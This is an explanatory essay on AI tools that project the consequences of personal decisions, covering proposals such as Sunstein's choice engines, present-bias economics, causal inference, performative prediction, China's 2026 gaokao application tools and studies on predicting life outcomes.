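# AI tools that project the consequences of choices: the case for and against

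## What projection tools are and why people want them

A projection tool shows a user the likely consequences of each option in a decision and leaves the choice to them. Simple ones have existed for a long time. The fuel economy label on a new car in the United States gives the yearly fuel cost and how much more or less the buyer would spend on fuel over five years than with an average vehicle. A pension calculator estimates retirement income from a monthly contribution. Each handles one type of decision and uses almost no information about the user. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make possible a more general tool that lets a user describe a decision in ordinary words and then predicts the likely consequences of each option for someone in that position.

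### From the decision to the choice

Take a warehouse worker of thirty-four who is thinking of training as a nurse. A projection tool would go through five steps.

1. It takes in the decision: the options (train now, train later, stay), the worker's savings and family situation, and how many years ahead matter.
2. It predicts the results of each option, including the option of changing nothing. What are the chances of finishing the course, and what would earnings and working hours look like at forty-five?
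3. It relates those results to what the worker values. Night shifts count for more with someone who wants evenings at home.
4. It shows the results, as figures, a written account or a simulation.
5. It stops, and the worker decides.

The output of these steps is a projection, a statement or simulation of what would probably follow if the user took a given option. A recommendation is advice to take a particular option. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. Those two figures are a projection, while "buy the efficient one" is a recommendation. A system that orders the car acts for the buyer, much as an employer does when it enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object.

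In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) lists what a good decision support tool should help with: finding options, working out which outcomes are possible, judging which are likely, valuing them, and trading them off against one another. A projection tool can inform the trade-off, but a tool that makes it for the user is recommending. In practice the distinction is blurry, because a tool that lists one option first or leaves another out has already partly made the trade-off for the user.

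Miller uses two imaginary friends to argue that tools should stop short of giving advice. Bluster announces the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what the person proposes, then offers evidence for and against that proposal and any alternatives the person raises. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 at a talk, three preferred Bluster. An audience poll is weak evidence, and experiments that Miller cites suggest that people like Prudence less in use than in principle. Designs that made participants do more of their own thinking, for instance by committing to an answer before they saw the machine's, slightly reduced their tendency to accept wrong answers, but participants liked those designs least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also concedes that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation, and that decision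 makers may prefer the easier option.

Miller therefore reserves the approach, called "evaluative AI", for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes where the person has time to explore, such as whether to retrain as a nurse. It is still largely a research programme. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a formal basis and a long-term agenda for it in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*.

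### Three proposals

The best-known proposal in this area, the "choice engine" of Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein, focuses more on recommending options than on projecting their consequences. People give the engine some information about themselves and their preferences, and it returns one or more recommendations. A shopper might ask for a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on its battery. For cars, the engine might rank the options Good, Better and Best, or show a single "Best For You" with the others a click away. Sunstein wants such engines to make up for missing information and behavioural biases, partly through projection. An engine could show, for example, that a car costs much more to buy but much less over the following five years. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) restates the proposal as a way of respecting freedom of choice, but this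 has not satisfied critics. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger is that the engine works.

*Design Sketches* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought that its authors describe as rough, sets out a "deep briefing" system that would do the work of an expert chief of staff. The system begins with a short conversation about the decision and what matters to the user, and may read the user's email for background. It then looks for precedents, models the other people with a stake, works out what might happen and how good or bad it would be, and tests each option for weak points over several timescales. It also identifies what is still unknown. If a missing fact is easy to find, the system finds it; otherwise, it adds "find out more first" to the list of options. The user receives a brief on the leading options and their trade-offs, with a level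 of confidence for each point, and can expand a section or change an assumption and run the analysis again.

Forethought names two obstacles. People find it hard to put everything relevant about their situation into words, and language models do worse the more a case depends on its details. The second is a problem for projection tools because people in standard situations can often get standard advice already.

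The "guardian angel" in the same note runs in the background of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, without waiting for a request. One set of detectors looks for common pitfalls (financial, legal, privacy, interpersonal), and another looks for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the tool does nothing or shows a faint visual cue, a question, or an explicit warning with its reasoning. The user can also set it to alert a trusted outsider. It offers one-click options to rewrite the message, postpone it or ask someone else to look at it. Forethought's suggested first product is a plug-in that catches angry emails before they go out. This is a narrow form of projection, a forecast that the user will regret one particular action, and it has to be right most of the time or people will switch it off. "Scenario planning on tap" is closer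 to pure projection. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists it as a way to explore the likely implications of different courses of action.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more personal tool, built by the MIT Media Lab and its partners. A user names two options for a pending decision, answers questions about their life and hopes, and supplies a photograph and a voice recording. For each option, the system produces a talking portrait of the user aged by thirty years, and the user can ask it how life turned out. The system can also add a third option that the user had not mentioned. The designers call the portraits "simulations, not prophecies" and do not claim to know which path is best, though their experiment with 192 young adults found that the conversations shifted decisions.

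All of these tools differ from a social media feed in what counts as success. A feed funded by advertising earns more the longer people look at it, so its maker has an engagement incentive, meaning a reason to maximise the time or attention users give it. The maker of a chatbot has the same incentive if revenue depends on users coming back. A projection tool may have succeeded when someone spends twenty minutes on a pension decision and does not return for years. Forethought would have its guardian angel optimise for what users later endorse rather than for their momentary impulses. The difference is more in purpose and funding than in technology. Ordinary chatbots can already do some of what these sketches describe, and Sunstein warns that a self-interested company could use a choice engine to exploit the biases it is supposed to correct.

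### Why people choose badly for the long term

People can fail to serve their own long-term interests in three ways. They may misjudge the consequences of a choice, like the warehouse worker who has no idea what nurses earn. They may know the consequences but give them little weight. Or they may decide well but not follow through, and still have the application form in a drawer the next spring.

*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) uses the word "internality" for harm that a choice does to the chooser's own later self, as opposed to an externality, which falls on other people. One of its examples is the workaholic. Long hours wear down family life, which makes time at home less pleasant and work more attractive by comparison, so the workaholic works even more and the harm grows. Herrnstein and colleagues class the failure as cognitive if the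 workaholic hasn't noticed this pattern, and as motivational if the workaholic sees it but finds the office irresistible anyway.

They describe an earlier experiment in which an internality was easy to miss. Seventeen people had ten minutes to earn money by pressing one of two keys, at two cents a press, with a short wait after each press. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2. But the more often a person had pressed key 1 in the last ten turns, the longer the wait after either key. The best strategy was to press key 2 every time, but nobody did. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, although pressing key 1 every time earned only 67% of what the best strategy would have paid.

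Nobody had told these subjects how the waits worked, so ignorance could explain the result. In the 1993 experiments, however, some subjects were told explicitly how to maximise their earnings, and the instructions only partly corrected the error. The stakes were a few dollars and a dull hour, much smaller than in a decision about a career or a marriage. Still, the experiments are early evidence that people may not act on consequences as soon as they can see them.

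### Present bias

Economists usually model the underweighting of the future as present bias: giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so that people abandon plans they made in advance when the moment comes. The usual formula values a course of action as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is how good or bad things are for the person now, u₁ is the same for one period later, and so on. The factor δ (delta) discounts the future at a steady rate. The factor β (beta), between 0 and 1, marks down everything later than now by the same extra proportion. With β equal to 1 only the steady discounting remains, and a person's ranking of two future dates never changes just because the dates have come closer. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took the formula from work of 1968 on altruism between generations and applied it to the conflict between a person's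 present and future selves.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate the conflict with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1 most people would be tempted to wait. The formula reproduces this because in February β shrinks both amounts equally, so seven hours still counts as less than eight. On April 1 β shrinks only the later work, so a person compares 7 with 8β and puts the work off if their β is below 0.875.

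Now suppose an effort costs 100 today and brings a benefit of 130 in a year, with δ set to 1 for simplicity. A person with a β of 0.7 values that benefit at 91, so they decline. A year earlier, the same person would have planned to accept, because β would have reduced the cost too, to 70, leaving a gain of 21. Declining creates an internality because the later self goes without 130 so that the present self can save 100. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether we treat the two selves as one person. Sunstein questions doing so but then adopts that view. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it natural in most situations to ask what the person would want from a long-run perspective, though few of their own comparisons rely on that perspective.

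Failing to follow through comes from the same bias together with a false belief about oneself. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect their future selves to share their present priorities, and sophisticated if they foresee the change. Suppose an application takes 100 in effort and brings 200 next year, less 10 for every day of delay. With a β of 0.7, applying today is worth 140 − 100 = 40, while applying tomorrow seems to be worth 0.7 × (190 − 100) = 63. The naive person waits, and makes the same choice each day until the payoff is too small to justify applying, so they never get the money. A sophisticated person with the same β can work out that if they don't apply today, they will wait five days, by which time the payoff will be down to 150. Seen from today, that is worth only 0.7 × (150 − 100) = 35, so they apply now.

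### Where a projection changes the choice

A projection is most obviously useful to someone who has misjudged the consequences. In the earlier example, an effort of 100 brings a benefit of 130. A person with a β of 0.9 who believes the benefit is only 110 values it at 99 and declines. If a projection tool convinces them that it is 130, they value it at 117 and accept. The same information doesn't change the decision of the person with a β of 0.7, who values a benefit of 130 at 91 and still declines.

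More generally, a person accepts when β times the believed payoff exceeds the cost. Correcting the belief from 110 to 130 therefore changes the decision only for people whose β lies between about 0.77 and 0.91. People with a higher β would have accepted anyway, and those with a lower β still decline after the correction.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated average β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, with real effort somewhere in between. In this example, correct information would change neither average person's decision, because someone with a β of 0.94 would accept even at 110 and someone with a β of 0.75 would refuse even at 130. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen for the example, and individuals differ from the average. Still, it suggests that correct information can be worth a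 good deal to some people and nothing to others.

The range widens when the payoff is large relative to the cost. At a β of 0.7, Sunstein's $8,000 in fuel savings still feels like $5,600, far more than the extra $800. Present bias of ordinary strength cannot explain why anyone refuses that bargain, so the reason must be ignorance, inattention or a preference for some other car. A projection tool has most to offer when people neglect options like this one, with modest costs and large payoffs.

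Even then, people have to absorb the information. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues of how car buyers responded when misstated fuel economy figures were corrected. The buyers hardly responded, and they valued a dollar of future fuel costs at 16 to 39 cents of purchase price. Present bias over money would normally produce a much smaller discount, though other research Sunstein cites questions whether buyers neglect fuel costs at all. Calorie labels raise a related worry because they seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them, as with the two people in the example.

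A tool could also make projections about the user's own conduct, such as "people in your position who put this off usually never do it." That would turn a naive procrastinator into a sophisticated one, meaning one who foresees their own delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this knowledge always leaves a person better off when the unpleasant part comes first and the benefit later. With temptations, it can leave them worse off, because someone who expects to give in next week may see less point in holding out today.

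### The case for the tools, and what it depends on

The strongest argument for projection tools starts from how little most people know when they make their biggest decisions. Good analysis is expensive. Forethought envisions briefs that would take a team of analysts days to prepare, which a government minister can order but a warehouse worker cannot. If AI makes that work nearly free, people could avoid many mistakes at little cost. The tool only needs to supply facts about consequences, because users can weigh them by their own values about what makes a life go well. Even economists who distrust government efforts to correct people's choices accept that missing information is worth providing.

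Personal projections also have an advantage over measures that treat everyone alike, because people can consult a projection tool when they want one and ignore it when they do not. Sunstein reports that home energy reports save people money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. A projection tool can help even the person with a β of 0.7 if they use it long before the moment of choice. A year ahead, they would plan to accept and could make it hard to back out later.

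For this to work in a given case, all of the following have to hold:

- The person brings the decision to the tool, and early enough. Forethought concedes that many people will not care enough to seek such products out.
- The predictions are accurate for this person, and describe the difference that each option would make to them.
- The tool, or the user, judges correctly what those outcomes would be like to live with.
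- The options on the screen include the ones worth considering, and the presentation does not tilt the choice.
- The user believes the projection about as much as it deserves, and gives the future enough weight to act on it.
- The user carries the decision out.
- Whoever builds the tool has good reason to keep it honest.

If each of these held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, all seven would hold together a little less than half the time. Some failures are also worse than others. Ignoring a projection leaves the user where they were, but a wrong projection can do harm. If the true payoff had been 90 and the screen had shown 130, the person with a β of 0.9, who would otherwise have declined, would have spent 100 to get 90.

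## Predicting what would follow from each option

A tool can show a payoff of 130 when the true payoff is 90, even if every record in its data is correct. This usually happens because the tool has estimated something slightly different from what the user asked about. The warehouse worker wants to know what would change if they trained as a nurse. Records of nurses show how nurses' lives have gone, but nurses are not a random sample of warehouse workers. The worker needs the causal effect of training, which is the difference training makes to the same person, rather than the difference between people who trained and people who did not.

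### What people who took the option can and cannot show

Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of an outcome Y among people for whom X is true, such as the chance of earning over 60,000 among people with a degree. Observing people is enough to estimate it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervened to make X happen while leaving everything before it unchanged. A person choosing between two options needs this second probability for each of them.

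Suppose a degree adds 4,000 a year to everyone's pay, and that strong students are more likely to take it.

| | Pay with the degree | Pay without it | Share of those who take it | Share of those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong students | 72,000 | 68,000 | 80% | 30% |
| Other students | 52,000 | 48,000 | 20% | 70% |

People with the degree earn 0.8 × 72,000 + 0.2 × 52,000 = 68,000 on average. People without it earn 0.3 × 68,000 + 0.7 × 48,000 = 54,000. A tool that compares the two averages shows a gain of 14,000, but the degree raises each person's earnings by only 4,000. The other 10,000 arises because strong students earn 20,000 more with or without the degree, and their share is 50 percentage points higher among those who took it. If the degree costs 6,000 a year in loan repayments, someone who takes it because of the tool's estimate loses 2,000 a year.

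More data of the same kind won't help. With a million records, the tool would be very sure of the 14,000.

If the tool knows who the strong students are, it can compare like with like and then average over the whole population:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here z is the type of student, and the sum runs over the types. If equal numbers take and skip the degree, 55% of all students are strong. The formula then gives average pay of 63,000 if every student took the degree and 59,000 if none did, a difference of 4,000, as before.

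The formula works only if z includes everything that influenced both the choice and the pay, and real data seldom do. Suppose the tool has a test score that sorts students by ability correctly four times in five. Comparing people with the same score would give an estimated gain of about 10,200 among high scorers and 12,100 among low scorers, or roughly 11,000 overall. Even this fairly good measure of ability would remove less than a third of the error.

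### Where causal knowledge comes from

Randomised trials avoid the problem by assigning the option at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. They have overturned conclusions that large sets of records seemed to support. For years, women who took hormone therapy after menopause had less heart disease than women who did not, and many doctors took this as evidence that the therapy protected them. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped its test of combined hormone therapy early. Heart disease had been slightly more common among the women taking it.

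Nobody will run a randomised trial on whom to marry, and few people would let chance decide their career. Trials also tend to end before the consequences people care about have played out, and they enrol volunteers, who may differ from other people. Older results may no longer apply, because a trial of retraining from thirty years ago measured its effects in a different labour market.

Sometimes an accident or a rule sorts people almost at random, much as a coin toss would. Universities that admit by score accept one applicant and turn away another who scored a single point lower, though the two are otherwise much alike. Kirkeboen, Leuven and Mogstad (2016), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, used such cut-offs in Norway. They found that fields of study had widely different effects on earnings, for many fields as large as the usual pay advantage of going to college. Because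 Norwegian applicants rank their choices, the economists could also hold fixed what each person would have studied otherwise. This matters because the effect of studying engineering depends on whether the alternative is teaching or law. The method covers only people near a cut-off, so it is of little use to someone who would get in easily, or who is thirty-four and has never applied.

Adjusted records cover far more people and decisions, but the adjustment may miss something. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested how serious this risk was. An American job training programme had assigned places at random, so its average effect on earnings was known. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys, applied the adjustments economists then used, and often got an estimate far from the trial's. Methods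 have improved since, but a tool still cannot adjust for a trait that nobody recorded, such as how much someone wanted to leave their old job.

Simulation models calculate results from stated rules. A pension calculator needs no comparison group because compound interest works the same way for everyone, but its results depend on inputs that may be wrong. Saving 200 a month for thirty years comes to about 166,000 at 5% interest and about 117,000 at 3%, and the calculator cannot predict which rate will hold. A model of a whole career needs many more such assumptions, several of them about how people behave.

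The last source is a language model's general knowledge, which covers almost any decision a user can describe. But its training text includes both careful studies and salary tables that only compare graduates with everyone else, and answers based on either read equally smoothly. The model is more useful for finding the studies and suggesting other possible explanations for a difference between groups. The MIT Media Lab's aged portraits, which are not meant as predictions, draw on this kind of knowledge.

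A good tool would combine a prediction of what the user will earn if nothing changes with an estimate of the option's effect. The prediction needs only P(Y | X), and ordinary records are enough to estimate it. The effect has to come from a trial, a cut-off or a careful adjustment. For one of the weaker students in the example, the tool would start from 48,000 and add 4,000. It should show where each number came from, because the second is usually much less reliable than the first.

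### From an average to one user

Even a sound estimate is an average for a group. In the example everyone gains 4,000, but the average would be the same if a fifth of people gained 20,000 and the rest gained nothing. Records can't directly show how much a particular user would gain, because each person experiences the outcome of only one of the two options.

Comparing the user with more similar people helps only up to a point, because a narrower group contains fewer people and gives a less precise estimate. Suppose pay varies by about 20,000 from person to person. With 10,000 people on each side of the comparison, the typical error in the estimated effect is under 300. With fifty on each side, it is 4,000, as large as the effect. A tool advertised as comparing the user with "people exactly like you" may therefore be reporting mostly noise. It should narrow the group only by features that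 are likely to change the effect or to have influenced the choice. For the warehouse worker, these probably include age at the start of training and having small children, but not home town.

The tool also has to describe people as they were before they chose. If it matches graduates and non-graduates by their present job, it leaves out whatever the degree did to get them that job. And it has to count everyone who started. Suppose 70% of those who begin nursing training finish and earn 6,000 more than they would have otherwise, while the 30% who drop out earn 3,000 less. The average effect of starting is a gain of 3,300. A tool that looked only at qualified nurses would show 6,000, but a worker choosing whether to start the course can't be sure of finishing it.

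These rules will often leave two or three defensible groups, and the tool can run the comparison with each. If training comes out ahead every time, the choice of group doesn't matter much. If the result depends on which group is used, the user should know that before relying on it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

So far the outcome has stayed put while the tool estimated it. Weather does that, but people read forecasts and respond to them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Ordinarily a forecaster looks for the model with the smallest average error on data that would have arrived anyway. In their version each model θ, once in use, produces its own distribution of cases, D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is the "performative risk":

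PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the model's error on a case z. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it as it is.

Suppose a university course admits 80% of applicants when nobody publishes a forecast, but published forecasts attract applicants, so each percentage point of forecast lowers the real chance by half a point. If a tool publishes 80%, only 40% are admitted. Retrained on that result, it publishes 40%, and 60% are admitted. It then publishes 60%, and 50% are admitted. The forecasts settle at about 53%, where forecast and result agree. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved error measures, repeated retraining settles like this if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If each point of forecast lowered the real chance by more than a point, the forecasts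 would swing further with each retraining.

An accurate forecast can still harm the people who hear it. Nursing students told they have an 80% chance of finishing might keep going after a failed exam, and 80% would finish. If they were told 40%, many might quit after the same exam and 40% would finish, so either forecast would come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, and showed that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A tool with a good track record may therefore still have discouraged people who would have done well. Choosing the 80% forecast because it produces more nurses is not a simple fix, because the tool would then be steering the outcome, an aim that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research,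 distinguishes from accuracy.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, connect this to Pearl's notation by treating the release of a prediction as an intervention. One of their examples is the property site Zillow, whose price estimates affect sale prices. On this view, using a projection tool involves two interventions, since the user reads a forecast about an option and also takes that option.

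In medicine, a prediction can do harm because a doctor acts on it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues analyse models that harm a group of patients when used to guide treatment, yet still appear accurate afterwards. Suppose patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of surviving the year with radiotherapy and 20% without it, while patients with slow-growing tumours have a 70% chance either way. In the past everyone received radiotherapy, so a model trained on hospital records predicts 40% for the first group and 70% for the second. Doctors see the 40%, decide that radiotherapy would only add to these patients' suffering, and stop giving it to them.

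Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, with twenty more deaths per hundred patients than before. Yet the model looks better on the usual test, discrimination, which measures how often it gives a survivor a better score than someone who died. With equal numbers of each kind of tumour, and counting ties as half, discrimination rises from 65% to 75%.

Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, would reveal that 40% had become 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for the treatment decision, because its use has changed nothing. So neither test can show that a model helps, which requires comparing how patients fare with and without it.

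The model in this example estimated P(Y | X) under the hospital's past treatment practices, but the doctors took the estimate as a measure of whether treatment would help. A tool that projected each option separately would have shown 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, and the doctors would have been unlikely to misread it. A forecast such as "you will probably stay at the warehouse" can fail because the worker reads it and leaves, whereas "if you train, you will probably earn more" holds whichever option the worker takes, unless reading it changes how hard they try or how many other people train.

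### When many users see the same good option

A projection that is accurate for one user can become wrong when many users act on it. If an app sends everyone in town to a quiet beach, the beach will no longer be quiet. The same applies to jobs, flats and university places.

China's 2026 university admissions came close to a test of such tools. About 12.9 million people registered for the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). After the results, they had to choose among thousands of courses. Zhang's *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (2026) reports that around June 10, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance offered free AI tools to help them choose. The Ministry of Education relaunched its own service three days later, with past admissions data and surveys of graduates.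 Zhang cites an estimate by the Chinese market research firm iiMedia Research that about 78% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up an application plan.

Alibaba's Qwen is partly a projection tool and partly a recommender. It takes a student's subjects and score and produces a report with a full list of suggested courses. According to ITHome's *Alibaba's Qwen launches "China's first full-cycle university application agent"* (2026), the tool draws on past admissions and includes information on job prospects, further study and civil service exams.

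By June 25, three days after scores came out, Qwen had produced over 5 million reports, according to National Business Daily's *Three days after gaokao scores, Qwen has generated 5 million application reports* (2026). NetEase's *Using AI to fill in university applications becomes a new trend* (2026) gives Alibaba's count as of July 8, which was more than 40 million users and 23 million reports. An essay by wiwi, *AI can generate a hundred lives but not one more way back* (2026), puts the total at 15 million reports within five days of launch, but this conflicts with the count of 5 million on June 25, two weeks after the launch. The essay's observation that the reports added no university places is better supported.

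The tools gave many families guidance they would otherwise have lacked. An Alibaba manager told ITHome that fewer than 5% of families hire a professional to plan applications. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant and had known only of universities near the family's home town. Chatbots showed him where in the country his son's score would be high enough for admission.

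The standard method for predicting university admission in China compares a student's rank in the province with the lowest rank each course has admitted in past years, so it can fail when many students act on the same prediction. Suppose a course with 100 places has usually admitted students down to rank 10,000. Every tool now shows it as a safe choice to students ranked between 8,000 and 10,000, and 300 of them, spread evenly over that range, apply. The best 100 get in, the cut-off moves up to about rank 8,700, and 200 students miss a place they thought was safe. The next year, the tools use the new cut-off and send similar students elsewhere, so the course becomes easy to get into again. Chinese applicants already knew this pattern, which they call big and small years, and tools that all use the same tables could make it stronger.

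CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reported that Chinese education experts were warning of a surge in similar applications. This was also a forecast, since it was published on June 24, before anyone could count the similar applications. The tools may also spread applicants out, because a family that once considered only nearby universities now considers hundreds. The damage from similar applications is limited, because students in most provinces list dozens of choices and a student rejected from one usually drops to the next. Because the number of places is fixed, other students gain much of what one student loses.

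The job prospects in the reports have the same problem as the degree example, but in an extreme form. Chinese universities admit students mainly by exam score, so the graduates of a famous course were already strong students when they enrolled, and it is hard to tell from their salaries how much the course helped them. The universities' strict score cut-offs would allow a Norwegian-style comparison if someone linked admissions records to later earnings.

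In theory, crowding can leave people worse off even when every user has better information. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018), in *Informational Braess' paradox*, showed that drivers who learn about extra routes can end up with longer journeys, because others with the same knowledge choose the same routes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, similarly modelled firms ranking job applicants and found that hiring can get worse overall when all the firms use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

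*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides related experimental evidence, though it studied AI agents that act for people rather than projections that people read. In 77 scenarios, several users competed for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Either one agent served everyone or each user had a separate agent. With the shared computing budget, one agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

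Much of that loss had little to do with crowding. As teams of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. So although the experiment shows that serving each user separately can leave the group far short of what it could have had, it does not show that people reading separate projections would do equally badly. In the clinic, letting agents message each other did not reliably help, but giving them all the same firm booking rules raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent achieved.

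A projection tool has no such authority over its users, but it can account for its own influence. A company that has produced 23 million reports knows how many students it has pointed towards each course this summer, which past cut-offs don't show. It could lower the stated chance of admission as a course fills up with likely applicants, or vary which of several equally good courses it lists first. Each company has data only on its own users, though, and Caixin's *Chinese tech giants turn college admissions into latest AI battleground* (2026) describes the companies as competing hard for those users. The education ministry, which has its own tool, would be better placed to collect every company's counts and publish the total for each course while students can still change their lists.

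## How accurate predictions about a person's future are

Even a tool that estimates the right quantity and accounts for its own influence can be far off for most of its users. The size of the error depends on the outcome being predicted and how far ahead it is.

### How to score a prediction

You can check a tool's probabilities by counting how often the event happened among all the cases given the same probability. The tool is well calibrated if events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and its other probabilities were about as accurate. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 70% of nursing students finish the course, a tool that gives every applicant a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help applicants who want to know their own chances.

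The Brier score also rewards a tool for telling people apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

The student finishes: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
The student drops out: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Since 70% finish, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

The share of variance explained, or R², compares a tool's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than the average, and negative if they are worse. The table shows three perfectly calibrated tools.

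| Forecasts given to nursing applicants | Brier score | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to everyone | 0.21 | 0 |
| 78% to half of them, 62% to the rest | 0.204 | 0.03 |
| 90% to half of them, 50% to the rest | 0.17 | 0.19 |

An applicant would want to know whether they were in the 90% group or the 50% group, even with an R² of only 0.19. A low R² is more of a problem when predicting amounts of money. If incomes typically differ from the average by 20,000, predictions with an R² of 0.2 are still typically off by about 18,000, and predictions with an R² of 0.5 are off by about 14,000.

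### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 was the first large contest in predicting the course of people's lives. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth around 2000. Entrants received about 12,000 variables for each family, recorded up to the time the child was nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018) lists them: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

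In all, 160 teams submitted predictions. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one an earlier measure related to the outcome, did nearly as well as the winning models.

Researchers disagreed about the reason. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists the main explanations: social scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable.

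Savcisens and colleagues, in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), used Denmark's national records to turn the jobs, income, moves and diagnoses of millions of people into sequences of events. They trained a model called life2vec on these sequences, much as developers train a language model on text, and had it predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the following four years. It did better than insurers' actuarial tables and earlier machine learning methods. News reports put its accuracy at 78%, on a sample in which half the people had died.

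That figure means less for an ordinary user, because very few people of that age die within four years. Suppose 150 out of 10,000 do, and a model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It would flag 117 of the 150, along with 2,167 survivors, so only about 5% of the people it flagged would die. Such a warning might justify a check-up, but it would be a poor reason to retire early.

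### What newer studies have added

The Fragile Families Challenge covered only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age fifteen for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*). The median R² was 0.03, the same as for the middle tool in the table. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

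A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, about 0.6 for height and 0.53 for household income. All three tend to persist or develop steadily. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine nearly matched the best of the thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the elaborate procedure typically improved R² by 0.01 over a model with a single variable. A projection tool that starts by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are may therefore be hard to beat, and a long questionnaire may add less accuracy than users expect.

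Two patterns in these results are useful to designers. Outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about teenagers, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. Scales that combine several questions were also more predictable than other outcomes, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because chance variation in the individual answers partly cancels out. For the same reason, a worker's total earnings over ten years should be easier to predict than their job in any one year. In both comparisons, though, the groups overlapped a great deal.

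Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning on about 2,100 families, which leaves open whether newer methods or more data would do better. Researchers tried both in a Dutch contest called PreFer. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known, while others used official records covering about 6 million people, including their income, work, housing and family networks.

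The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of new parents that a model identified with the share of people it predicted would have a child who did. A perfect score is 1. The best model built on official records scored 0.59. It found 64% of the new parents, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model scored 0.76. It found two thirds of the new parents, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The survey model's lead shrank but did not disappear when the organisers allowed for the higher share of new parents in the survey sample.

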